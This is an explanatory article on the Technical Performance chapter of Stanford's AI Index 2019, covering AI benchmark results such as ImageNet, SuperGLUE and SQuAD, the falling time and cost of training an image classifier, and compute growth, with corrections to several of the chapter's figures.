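# The Technical Performance Chapter of the Stanford AI Index 2019 Report: Benchmarks, Training Cost and Compute

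## What was the Technical Performance chapter, and how was it compiled?

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University that gathers data on artificial intelligence (AI). "Technical Performance" is the third of nine chapters in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* by Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019). The 24-page chapter tracks AI systems' results on standard tests, the time and cost of training an image classifier, and the computing power used in the largest training runs.

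The report's opening highlights include three findings from the chapter. The time to train a large image classification system on rented cloud computers had fallen from about three hours in October 2017 to about 88 seconds in July 2019, and the cost had fallen similarly. Progress had been "remarkably rapid" on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, although systems still did less well on tests of reasoning and of human-like concept learning. The computing power used to produce AI results had doubled every two years before 2012, in line with Moore's law (the long-run trend in computer chips), and every 3.4 months afterward. VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019) reported the 88-second figure on the day of release, 11 December 2019. Four days later, Klein's *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound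 Growth* (2019) repeated that figure and also gave the 3.4-month doubling time.

### Authors, purpose and editions

A steering committee of nine led the work. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, chaired it, and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International coordinated the report. The other members were Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT), Jack Clark (OpenAI), John Etchemendy and Juan Carlos Niebles (both Stanford), Barbara Grosz (Harvard), Terah Lyons (Partnership on AI) and James Manyika (McKinsey Global Institute). Saurabh Mishra managed the project and edited the report. The index is based at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The institute's announcement, *HAI Institute's latest AI Index Report covers 3 times as many data sets*, credits more than 35 sponsoring partners and data contributors. Klein names Google, OpenAI, McKinsey and PwC among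 them.

The project grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), a Stanford study that Eric and Mary Horvitz endowed. AI100 reviews the field at long intervals, and its faculty director, Russ Altman, wanted more continuous measurements to go with these reviews, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. Shoham conceived the index and recruited the first committee, which already included Perrault, Brynjolfsson and Clark. AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao paid for the first edition.

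The AI Index's stated mission is to give policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public unbiased and "rigorously-vetted" data to help them develop intuitions about a complex field. Shoham told VentureBeat that the committee had set out to be "religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". In October 2019 it held a workshop at which more than 150 experts discussed the problems of measuring AI.

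The chapter's figures on computing power came from OpenAI, which employed Clark, a member of the committee. OpenAI had published them in a blog post, *AI and compute* (2018), whose acknowledgments thank Clark for his help. The chapter names OpenAI and links to the post, which includes worked calculations that an outsider can redo. Clark's connection to OpenAI is a reason to check the figures, but not to discard them. Similarly, Google contributed to the report and developed the system that came closest to the human score on SuperGLUE.

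The first edition of the AI Index appeared in 2017. The second followed on 12 December 2018, according to Stanford News' *A Stanford-led survey of trends in artificial intelligence finds advances*, and the third a year later. The fourth, Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), came out in March 2021, so no edition is titled 2020. Before writing it, the staff asked more than 140 readers what they wanted changed. In response, they expanded the technical chapter and did more of their own analysis for it. The 2019 chapter, by contrast, mostly compiles other people's measurements.

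### Basic terms

Most of the charts concern neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable values. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and repeatedly changes those values to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference recurs with every use, and OpenAI judged in 2018 that most neural-network computing went to inference. The three-hour, 88-second and 3.4-month figures all concern training. Training and inference usually run on accelerators, chips suited to neural-network arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

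A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items should not appear in a system's training data, since a high score may otherwise reflect only memorization. Benchmark makers therefore commonly split their data into a training set, a validation set that developers use to check and adjust their systems, and a test set held back for the final score.

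A human baseline is the score that a particular person or group got on the same items, so "human-level" is always relative to whoever took the test. The SuperGLUE baseline came from crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. The baseline for the image benchmark ImageNet came from one person who, according to a footnote in the chapter, does not represent a large population.

ImageNet is a public collection of more than 14 million labeled images, which Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators created in 2009. Its yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, required systems to sort images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a neural network that revived interest in deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. The contest ended in 2017, but researchers kept reporting scores on its images.

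ImageNet scores come in two forms. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the system's first guess is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses, so it is never lower than top-1 accuracy. The difference matters when an image shows several objects but has only one official label. If a photograph labeled "dog" also shows a bicycle, a system that guesses "bicycle" first and "dog" second is wrong under top-1 but correct under top-5. The chapter's main ImageNet chart uses top-1 accuracy, while DAWNBench, the Stanford contest that supplied most of the chapter's training-time data, set a target of 93% top-5 accuracy.

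The chapter's comparison of training costs is based on the ResNet, or residual network, a type of network that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015. Very deep networks had been hard to train. In a ResNet, a shortcut adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so a block that computes *F*(*x*) from its input *x* passes on *F*(*x*) + *x*. Each block only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes it practical to train networks of more than a hundred layers.

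### Contents and sources

The chapter moves from images and video to language, and then to computing power. The table gives its charts in order.

| Part of the chapter | What it measures | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Accuracy in classifying images | Review of papers on arXiv |
| ImageNet training | Time and cloud cost of training a classifier | DAWNBench, and its successor MLPerf for the latest time |
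| CIFAR-10 | Quality of computer-generated images | Papers with Code |
| Cityscapes | Labeling every pixel of a street scene | Papers with Code |
| ActivityNet | Finding and naming activities in long videos | Contest organizers |
| Visual Question Answering | Answering questions about images | Contest organizers |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | Sets of language-understanding tasks | Public leaderboards |
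| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | Public leaderboard, and DAWNBench for training time |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Grade-school science questions | Leaderboards of the Allen Institute for AI |
| Commercial translation | Number and quality of translation services | Intento |
| Omniglot | Learning new handwritten characters from few examples | Progress report by the challenge's creators |
| Computational capacity | Computing power in the largest training runs | OpenAI |

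A leaderboard is a public ranking of the systems that teams have submitted to a benchmark. For the GLUE leaderboard, the organizers score each task separately and average the results. Teams can also submit privately, but the AI Index left those submissions out.

Papers with Code was a website that matched research papers with their code and kept tables of the best results. Its staff collected scores both automatically and by hand, and users contributed a large share based on their own interests. According to the technical appendix, coverage was thin for some applications, such as medicine, where papers are often behind paywalls.

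For ImageNet, the AI Index did its own search of arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Perrault and colleagues used scores on the contest's 2012 validation set, which anyone can download, because only the organizers had the test set. They dated each score by the day the paper first appeared but took the number from its most recent version, so the chart can place a score earlier than it was reported. They used ensembles, in which several networks pool their guesses, for the three earliest models and single networks for papers from 2014 onward. Pooling usually raises accuracy, so this choice favors the early entries and, if anything, understates later progress.

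The translation data came from Intento, a startup that helps customers choose among commercial AI services. For each language pair, Intento took a random sample of 2,000 sentences and used an automatic score called hLEPOR to compare each service's output with a human reference translation. The sentences came mainly from public collections of news text. Intento recognized that translation companies had probably trained on such collections, but it checked and found no sign that this had inflated the scores.

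Several people who supplied data also supplied the commentary. Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University developed GLUE and SuperGLUE, explained what progress on them meant, and Intento's chief executive discussed the translation market. These contributors knew the measurements well but were not independent judges of them. Bowman did, however, stress that nobody had yet solved language understanding "in any satisfying way".

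### The rule for choosing scores

For GLUE and ARC, Perrault and colleagues kept only scores that beat all previous submissions. For ImageNet they likewise picked the top result at each point in time. A chart of this kind shows a running maximum. If submission *i* arrived on date *tᵢ* with score *sᵢ*, the height of the line on date *t* is

*M*(*t*) = max { *sᵢ* : *tᵢ* ≤ *t* }.

The line never falls, because a new submission can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. If every system submitted in a given year is worse than the previous year's leader, that year appears only as a gap between two points.

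Chance can also push the line upward. Suppose twenty teams submit systems with the same true accuracy of 80%, and luck moves each score independently with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the twenty will score about 81.9% on average, so the chart will tend to show a rise of nearly two points even though all the systems are equally good. Luck of this size cannot explain why scores rose by more than twenty points on several benchmarks in the chapter, but small gains near the top of a chart deserve much less weight.

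In the 2021 edition, Stanford HAI discussed the limitation that most technical measures show only the best system at each date on a fixed benchmark. It added analyses that divide the credit for progress among individual systems, and applied them to two problems in symbolic reasoning: automated theorem proving and the satisfiability of logical formulas.

Not every chart in the 2019 chapter follows the rule. Intento replaced some of its test texts between studies because it preferred current material to strict comparability. It found that a replacement could move scores by up to 10% in either direction, so a translation score could fall even if no service had gotten worse.

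### The list of human-level milestones

The chapter follows its charts with a list of 18 occasions when AI matched or beat human performance. Eleven involve games, counting the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The list begins with Othello, in which a program beat the highest-ranked US player in 1989. It continues through checkers, chess, Go and poker to StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a top professional in 2019. The final entry is a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

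Most of the list, 15 entries, had already appeared in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018). The 2019 text refers to two additions, but there are three: AlphaStar, the retinopathy system, and DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, which appears under 2018.

The standard of human performance varies between entries. IBM's Deep Blue is listed for defeating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, is listed for defeating amateurs, with a note that it had failed to beat professionals. Google's system for grading prostate cancer reached 70% accuracy, against an average of 61% for the general pathologists in the same study. The AlphaFold entry includes no human score.

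Both editions carry the same warning above the list that the tasks are highly specific and that the achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". Speaking to VentureBeat about the language benchmarks, Shoham similarly said that a system's performance drops dramatically outside the domain of its test.

The chapter ends with three open questions from the committee: how to measure the efficiency of AI systems as well as their ability, how to weight the parts of a benchmark that combines many tasks, and how to track tasks on which nobody is making progress. The last question affects the whole chapter, because many measures exist only for tasks that AI systems can already partly do, so together they tend to show more progress than a fair sample of all tasks would. The chapter included Omniglot partly to offset this. In three years, researchers had made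 notable progress on one of its five tasks and less on the other four.

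## What did the benchmark scores show, and how far could they be trusted?

By December 2019, when the chapter appeared, AI systems had passed the human baselines on ImageNet, GLUE and both versions of SQuAD, and a Google system was within a point of the baseline on SuperGLUE. Systems did less well on school science questions and on learning new characters from a single example. The printed scores agree with later sources, apart from a few small errors. They are harder to interpret, because some human baselines are based on very few people, and a system can do well on a test without having the skill the test was meant to measure.

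### ImageNet

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* shows that in December 2012 the best system's first guess was wrong for about four in ten ImageNet pictures. By January 2021 a Google model had reduced this to about one in ten, a top-1 accuracy of 90.2%. The 2019 report's chart ends on 17 November 2019 and covers most of that improvement.

Three of the newest models on the 2019 chart had also trained on pictures from outside ImageNet, so the AI Index plotted them separately. Developers can, for example, train a network on Instagram photographs first and then on ImageNet. By 2021 the best model trained only on ImageNet had reached 86.5%, 3.7 points below the best model trained on extra pictures. Better methods and more computing power raised scores in both groups, but the higher scores also reflect larger collections of images.

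For the single networks on the chart, Perrault and colleagues used only single-crop results, in which the network sees one part of each picture. In multi-crop testing, a network looks at several parts and combines its guesses, which tends to raise its score. Because the validation set is public, developers can compare versions of a model on it and publish the best one, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

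The human baseline, a top-5 error rate of about 5%, came from one Stanford graduate student, who practiced on 500 images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test images wrong. With that many images, sampling error is about 1.1 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. This doesn't include differences between people, which can't be estimated from one annotator. By 2016 the best systems had a top-5 error below 3%, clearly better than this student's, but nobody had measured how people in general would do.

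Even a clear win on ImageNet does not show how well a system handles other pictures. By 2021 researchers had built several harder variants to test this. ImageNet-Adversarial contains natural photographs that systems persistently misclassify, such as a butterfly on a carpet of similar texture. ImageNet-C adds fog, pixelation and other distortions to ordinary ImageNet pictures, and ImageNet-Rendition replaces photographs with 30,000 illustrations.

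### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE tests a single system on nine tasks: two about single sentences, three about similarity and paraphrase, and four about inference. In one inference item, the system reads that the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve has died of lung cancer and must decide whether it follows that Reeve had an accident. The right answer is no, because the text contains no evidence of an accident, even though Reeve did have one.

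Bowman's group released GLUE in May 2018, and by June 2019 the best system had passed the baseline for non-expert humans. The researchers had set that baseline by training crowdworkers, collecting several answers to each item and taking the majority vote. Voting cancels out some individual errors, so the baseline was harder to beat than a typical worker's score.

SuperGLUE, which followed in May 2019, has eight harder tasks. In an example Microsoft gives from one of them, the system is told that a child became immune to a disease and must choose whether the more plausible cause is that he avoided exposure or that he received the vaccine. At launch, the best system scored nearly 20 points below people. Within five months, Google's T5 scored 88.9.

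The chapter gives the human baseline as 89.9 in one place and 89.8 in another. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) lists human scores for each task, and they average 89.79, so 89.8 is correct. The table compares these human scores with those of Vega v2, Zhong and colleagues' model, which led the ranking in October 2022. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average, as the official total does.

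| SuperGLUE task | What the system must do | Humans | Vega v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| CB | Judge whether a claim within a text holds true | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark each possible answer to a question true or false | 66.9 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing word or phrase in a news text | 91.5 | 94.2 |
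| RTE | Decide whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 80.0 | 77.4 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| **Average** | | **89.8** | **91.3** |

Vega v2 beat the human average by 1.5 points but scored below humans on three of the eight tasks. About 70% of its total advantage came from MultiRC, where the human score was unusually low. Without that task, its lead shrinks to half a point. The committee's closing question was how to weight the parts of a combined benchmark, and here equal weighting let one task with a weak human baseline account for most of the lead.

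The human scores also came from different sources. SuperGLUE's creators took the scores for four of the tasks from earlier research, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. For the rest, they hired crowdworkers, who did a short training exercise and then labeled up to 30 items each. The note under the chapter's chart mentions only the crowdworkers.

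The committee's question about efficiency applies here too, because a chart of top scores doesn't show a model's size, how it was adapted to the tasks, or how much computing its training took. Vega v2, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network), outscored Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion and averaged 90.4. Zhong and colleagues concluded that making models ever larger might not be cost-effective. However, they had adapted Vega v2 to the individual tasks with several special techniques, and its main training still took 30 days on 320 high-end GPUs.

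### SQuAD

SQuAD tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. Suppose a passage states that Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911. Asked who won a second Nobel Prize that year, the system should mark the words "Marie Curie". SQuAD 1.1 has more than 100,000 such questions. SQuAD 2.0 adds over 50,000 similar-looking questions that the passage doesn't answer, such as who refused a second Nobel Prize in 1911. The system should decline to answer those.

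The F1 score gives partial credit. If *p* is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, and *r* is the share of the reference answer's words that the system found, then

F1 = 100 × 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

A system that answers "chemist Marie Curie" has *p* = 2/3 and *r* = 1, and so scores 80.

On SQuAD 1.1, the best F1 score rose from 67 in August 2016 to 95 in May 2019, a gain of 28 points in 33 months. On SQuAD 2.0, it rose by the same amount in 13 months, from 62 in May 2018 to 90 in June 2019. The 2021 AI Index gave a different starting score for SQuAD 2.0, 66.3, without explaining the change. It also reported that the best scores passed the human baselines of 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018 and 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019.

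The faster rise on SQuAD 2.0 is weak evidence that progress was speeding up. It reused the older test's questions, so developers began with systems that already handled much of it. They mainly had to add the ability to recognize questions with no answer.

### Patterns in the data

Bowman told the AI Index that researchers were solving hard language tasks "just about as fast as we can dream them up". But he denied that they had solved language understanding. The chapter warns that successful systems may be exploiting statistical patterns in the test data.

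For example, suppose the people who write false statements for an inference test often use the word "not". A system could learn to answer "does not follow" whenever it sees that word, without using the passage. Holding back a test set would not expose this, because the same people wrote the test items, with the same pattern. The system would then fail on text from other sources, which fits the sharp drop in performance outside a test's domain that Shoham described to VentureBeat.

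Language models may also score well by memorizing answers. VentureBeat cited research in which 60% to 70% of the answers that models gave also appeared in the benchmarks' training sets. This overlap makes a high score weaker evidence of understanding, though it does not prove that a model memorized an answer.

Bowman said in 2019 that researchers could see clear weaknesses in current methods but had no clear and fair way to measure them. SuperGLUE, for example, checks for gender bias using pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of one pronoun. A poor result is good evidence of bias, but a system that does well can still be biased.

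### Science questions, pictures and new characters

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. One question for eighth graders explains that high-pressure systems stop air from rising to colder regions where water can condense. It then asks whether fog, rain, drought or a tornado will probably result if such a system stays over an area for a long time. The test's makers ran two simple programs on all the questions, one that looked up relevant text and one that relied on which words tend to occur together. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

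By September 2019 the top ARC scores were 85.4% on the Easy Set and 67.7% on the Challenge Set. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A system that offers *N* answers, one of them correct, gets 1/*N* of a point, so hedging gives no advantage. The chapter's text includes no human score, so readers can't compare the 67.7% with a pupil's performance. ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

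In Visual Question Answering (VQA), a system answers free-form questions about images. The winning entry in 2019 scored 75.28%, up 2.85 points from the year before. This was lower than the scores on SQuAD, but people scored only 80.8% on VQA, so the best system reached about 93% of the human score. Ten people answered each question, and they often disagreed, chose different words or made spelling mistakes. Percentages from different benchmarks can be compared only when the human baselines are also given.

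The Omniglot Challenge calls for a single model that can do five things with handwritten characters:

- recognize a new character after seeing one example
- break a character down into its pen strokes
- draw new examples of a given character
- invent characters that fit a given alphabet
- invent characters from scratch

In the recognition task, the model sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must find another example of it among other characters from the same alphabet. Neural networks had improved at this by 2019, but they still did worse than Bayesian program learning, the method developed by the challenge's creators. This method represents each character as a small program for drawing it.

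Omniglot's creators judged its drawing tasks with "visual Turing tests", in which people try to tell a machine's drawings from human ones. Later researchers did not adopt this measure, so Perrault and colleagues could only compare drawings by eye. Some neural networks varied a character too much, and another varied it too little. Brenden Lake, one of the creators, told the AI Index that no single number or task could capture progress on the challenge. This matters for the committee's question about how to track areas where AI is making no progress, because Omniglot covered such an area but produced no score that could be charted.

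### The SuperGLUE forecast

The chapter also includes a forecast of future scores. The AI Index and Metaculus, a forecasting website, had asked the public whether a single language model would average at least 90 on SuperGLUE by May 2020. The median of 127 predictions was a 90% chance.

No single language model reached the target score by May 2020, although the final community forecast had put the chance at 85% (Metaculus, *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score*, 2019). T5 had needed only 1.1 more points, which probably explains the confidence, but those points took much longer to gain than the earlier ones. Barnett (2020), in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, asked Metaculus users when a system would reach the human score, and the answer turned out to be 30 December 2020. The following week Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa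 had scored 89.9. The company reached 90.3 only by pooling several copies of the model.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The printed forecast scores 0.81, while an uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single miss does not prove bad judgment, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Forecasters did much better once benchmark scores had leveled off. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14* (2020) had a community forecast of 90.5, and the true figure was 90.4.

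### What became of the benchmarks

In January 2021 Bowman told VentureBeat that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin. The margin did prove small, as the top score had risen by only one more point by October 2022, when less than a point separated the five leading systems.

| Benchmark | Best score in the 2019 chapter | Systems passed the human baseline | In the 2021 edition? |
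|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Top-5 error below 3% | 2015 | Yes |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 95 | September 2018 | Yes |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 90 | March 2019 | Yes |
| GLUE | Above the non-expert baseline | June 2019 | No |
| SuperGLUE | 88.9 | December 2020 | Yes |
| VQA | 75.28% | Not by 2020, when the best score was 76.4% | Yes |
| ARC | 67.7% (Challenge Set) | No baseline in the chapter's text | No |
| Omniglot | No overall score | Not on the challenge as a whole | No |

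The 2021 edition dropped GLUE, which had become too easy for systems. It also dropped ARC and Omniglot, on which systems had done less well. It added other reasoning tests, including one in which a system must answer a question about a film scene and justify its answer. The best system scored 70.5 on that test, compared with 85 for people.

ImageNet still had its own section in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). In the newest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), ImageNet, VQA, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0 appear only as lines on a chart that shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. Human top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is 94.9%, so even a perfect system could reach only 105% on this scale. A flat line just above 100% may therefore mean that scores are near the test's maximum, not that progress has stopped.

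The newer tests are much harder, but some are wearing out just as fast:

- **GPQA Diamond** asks graduate-level science questions. Experts score 81.2%, and the best AI result reached 93% in 2025.
- **MMLU-Pro** has over 12,000 questions on many subjects, with ten options each. The leader in early 2026 scored 91.2%, and the top 15 models were within about four points of one another.
- **ARC-AGI-2** asks a system to infer the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples. The top score in February 2026 was 84.6%.
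- **Humanity's Last Exam** collects very difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects. The best score rose from under 10% in 2024 to 38.3% in 2025, and systems still often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Other new tests measure whether a system can complete a piece of work. On OSWorld, which consists of tasks on a real computer, the best score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can repair faults in real software. Stanford HAI gives the best performance on it as "close to 100%" in one passage and as 76.8% in another. The higher figure is probably a percentage of the human baseline, since it accompanies a chart that uses that scale.

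Stanford HAI takes scores from public leaderboards and companies' announcements, and it assumes that the companies report accurately. It also warns that the tests contain mistakes, with rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks. The 42% is for GSM8K, a set of math problems. The chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, 21 of the 50 were faulty, and the error rate for GSM8K as a whole could be far lower.

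## How much faster and cheaper had it become to train an image classifier?

Training an image classifier became far faster and cheaper between 2017 and 2019, but the chapter's best-known figure, a fall from about three hours to 88 seconds, uses two unreliable times. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, the fastest run of October 2017 took ten days. The 88 seconds came from a different benchmark and is probably a misreading of about 77 seconds.

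### Time to accuracy

A Stanford research group called DAWN launched DAWNBench in November 2017. Many benchmarks measured only accuracy, according to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, and the group wanted to measure time and cost as well. For ImageNet, teams trained a network and recorded its accuracy on the validation set after every epoch, meaning one full pass through the training images. A team's time was how long the network took to reach 93% top-5 accuracy, and its cost was

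cost = hours of training × hourly price of the rented machines.

Teams could choose any network, training method, software and hardware. Many entries list a time but no cost.

The accuracy target is needed because some shortcuts speed up the arithmetic but make the network less accurate. For example, a computer can process images faster if it rounds numbers more coarsely, but the network may then never become as accurate. If speed were measured only in images per second, such a shortcut would look like an improvement even when it left the network far less accurate.

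The contest's organizers also tested the measure by repeating seven leading ImageNet entries four or five times each (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*). An entry's times typically varied by 2% to 12% around their average. Two entries sometimes missed the 93% accuracy target, and one of them reached it in only three of five runs. Small gaps between leaderboard times are therefore weak evidence that one entry is faster than another.

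The organizers also tested the networks on 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. The fast entries got 91.3% to 92.6% right by the top-5 measure, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, so the teams had gained speed with little or no loss of accuracy on new pictures.

### The claims and the leaderboard

The AI Index reported that training time fell between October 2017 and July 2019, a period it called "a year and a half". It also reported that the cost fell from over $2,323 in October 2017 to slightly over $12 in September 2018. The table shows the runs from Stanford DAWN's full leaderboard that are relevant to checking these claims.

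| Date | Team | Hardware | Time to 93% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Stanford DAWN | 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 10 h 42 min | $2,323.39 |
| October 2017 | Stanford DAWN | 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 h | $1,112.64 |
| April 2018 | fast.ai | 8 V100 GPUs | 2 h 57 min 28 s | $72.40 |
| April 2018 | Google | Half of a TPU pod | 30 min 43 s | Not listed |
| September 2018 | Google | Cloud TPU | 2 h 44 min 31 s | $12.60 |
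| May 2019 | Huawei | 128 V100 GPUs | 2 min 43 s | Not listed |

Fast.ai, a small research lab, completed the first training run of close to three hours in April 2018, six months after the chapter's date of October 2017. Google needed only half an hour that same month. The chapter's own cost section contradicts the three-hour figure, giving a training time of over 13 days for October 2017. The period from October 2017 to July 2019 is also 21 months, not a year and a half as the chapter states.

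The cost figures match the leaderboard, but the cheapest run, Google's at $12.60, took about 60 times as long as Huawei's record run, which has no listed price. As of July 2019, the fastest run with a listed price took 18 minutes and cost $118.07, and was by fast.ai and its partners. Nobody had shown that a classifier could be trained in a minute and a half for $12, though a reader might conclude this from combining the chapter's two claims.

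The prices for October 2017 also look wrong. They imply $7.20 an hour for the machine with four M60s and $4.56 an hour for the one with eight K80s. But in the contest's reading-comprehension results, Stanford DAWN priced an Amazon machine with one K80 at 90 cents an hour. At that rate, eight K80s would cost $7.20 an hour, exactly the price implied for the M60 machine. Someone probably swapped the two hourly prices. If so, the 13-day run cost about $1,471 and the 10-day run about $1,757, and the chapter's starting figure is more than 50% too high.

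The price of a training run also depends on how the customer rents the machine. DAWNBench used the standard on-demand rate, which put the fast.ai team's run at $72.40. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, objected that his team had used spot instances, spare machines that Amazon rented out for about a third of that rate, so he put the cost at $25.

### The 88 seconds

According to a note under the AI Index's chart, the July 2019 time came from MLPerf and used top-1 accuracy. MLPerf is a benchmark that a consortium of companies and universities created with help from DAWNBench's organizers. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the freedom DAWNBench gave teams had made it hard to compare hardware and software fairly. All teams in MLPerf's "closed" division therefore train the same version of a 50-layer ResNet with equivalent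 settings.

The timing rules differed too. According to insideHPC, timing in the July 2019 round began only when the program first read the training data, and the target was 75.9% top-1 accuracy. Leaving out start-up time favors MLPerf entries, especially those on very large systems. The two accuracy targets are probably about equally demanding, since the ordinary ResNet that Coleman and colleagues tried on the Flickr photographs scored 77.4% top-1 and 92.2% top-5.

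Both leading entries took less than 88 seconds. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's entry took 76.9 seconds on 1,024 TPU chips. NVIDIA's took 80 seconds on 1,536 GPUs, on its own system rather than in a public cloud.

The 88-second figure most likely comes from a mix-up of units. Google's time of 76.9 seconds is 1.28 minutes, and misreading "1.28" as one minute and 28 seconds gives 88 seconds. The same mistake with NVIDIA's time, 1.33 minutes, would give 93 seconds. Kharya's *NVIDIA Breaks Eight AI Performance Records* lists other results from the same round in decimal minutes, such as 18.47. The 2021 AI Index put the best time of 2019 at 1.3 minutes, which fits 76.9 seconds, while 88 seconds would round to 1.5 minutes. This evidence is indirect but consistent.

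The 2021 edition may contain a second error of this kind. It gives the best time of July 2020 as 47 seconds. *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google trained four MLPerf models, including the 50-layer ResNet, in 16 to 28 seconds each on 4,096 chips. If the published result was 0.47 minutes, the true time was 28 seconds.

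### The size of the gains

The speed-up depends heavily on which two runs one compares.

| Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 hours, as printed | 88 seconds, as printed | 123-fold |
| About 3 hours, as printed | Google's 76.9 seconds | 140-fold |
| fast.ai's run, April 2018 | Huawei's run, May 2019 | 65-fold |
| 10-day run, October 2017 | Huawei's run, May 2019 | About 5,400-fold |
| $2,323.39, as printed | $12.60 | 184-fold |
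| $1,112.64, the lower listed price | $12.60 | 88-fold |
| $1,471, if the hourly prices were swapped | $12.60 | 117-fold |

The 5,400-fold gain is the fairest answer to the chapter's question, because it compares the fastest runs on one benchmark at the start and end of the period. The printed figures therefore understate the gain in speed. But the October 2017 runs were the organizers' starting entries and used a 152-layer ResNet, while the later record holders used 50 layers. Some of the gain also came from engineers competing for the first time on a task that nobody had yet tuned for speed. The same caveats apply to the fall in cost.

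### Where the gains came from

Huawei's record run used 128 GPUs, 16 times as many as the 10-day run. Even if speed had risen in proportion to the number of GPUs, this would explain only a 16-fold gain. The remaining factor of about 340 came from better chips, better software and the smaller network.

In practice, speed rises more slowly than the number of chips. When fast.ai and its partners went from 64 GPUs to 128 in September 2018, with slightly different software, the time fell only from 18 minutes 53 seconds to 18 minutes 6 seconds. The cost nearly doubled, from $61.63 to $118.07. There are two main reasons:

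- **Communication.** The chips must keep exchanging their results. In an MLPerf run on 640 GPUs, Coleman and colleagues found that this took 65% of the time.
- **Larger batches.** With more chips, a network usually processes more images before each adjustment, so it makes fewer adjustments per epoch and needs more epochs. Mattson and colleagues report that going from about 4,000 images per batch to 16,000 raised the number of epochs from about 64 to more than 80, and the computation by 30%.

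In NVIDIA's MLPerf results, training faster on more GPUs took more total chip time. One server with 16 GPUs trained the network in 53 minutes, using about 14 GPU-hours. The 80-second run on 1,536 GPUs used about 34 GPU-hours. It trained the network 40 times as fast with 96 times as many GPUs, so at a fixed price per GPU-hour it would have cost 2.4 times as much. An industry analyst quoted in AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) said that only large companies could afford to take part.

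Software gains are easiest to see when different teams rented the same machine. In January 2018, a team needed 14 hours 38 minutes to train the classifier on an Amazon server with eight V100 GPUs. By April, fast.ai had cut this to under three hours, and in February 2019 GE Healthcare took 1 hour 45 minutes. Training had become 8.4 times faster in 13 months, and because the hourly price had not changed, the cost fell by the same factor, from $358.22 to $42.66.

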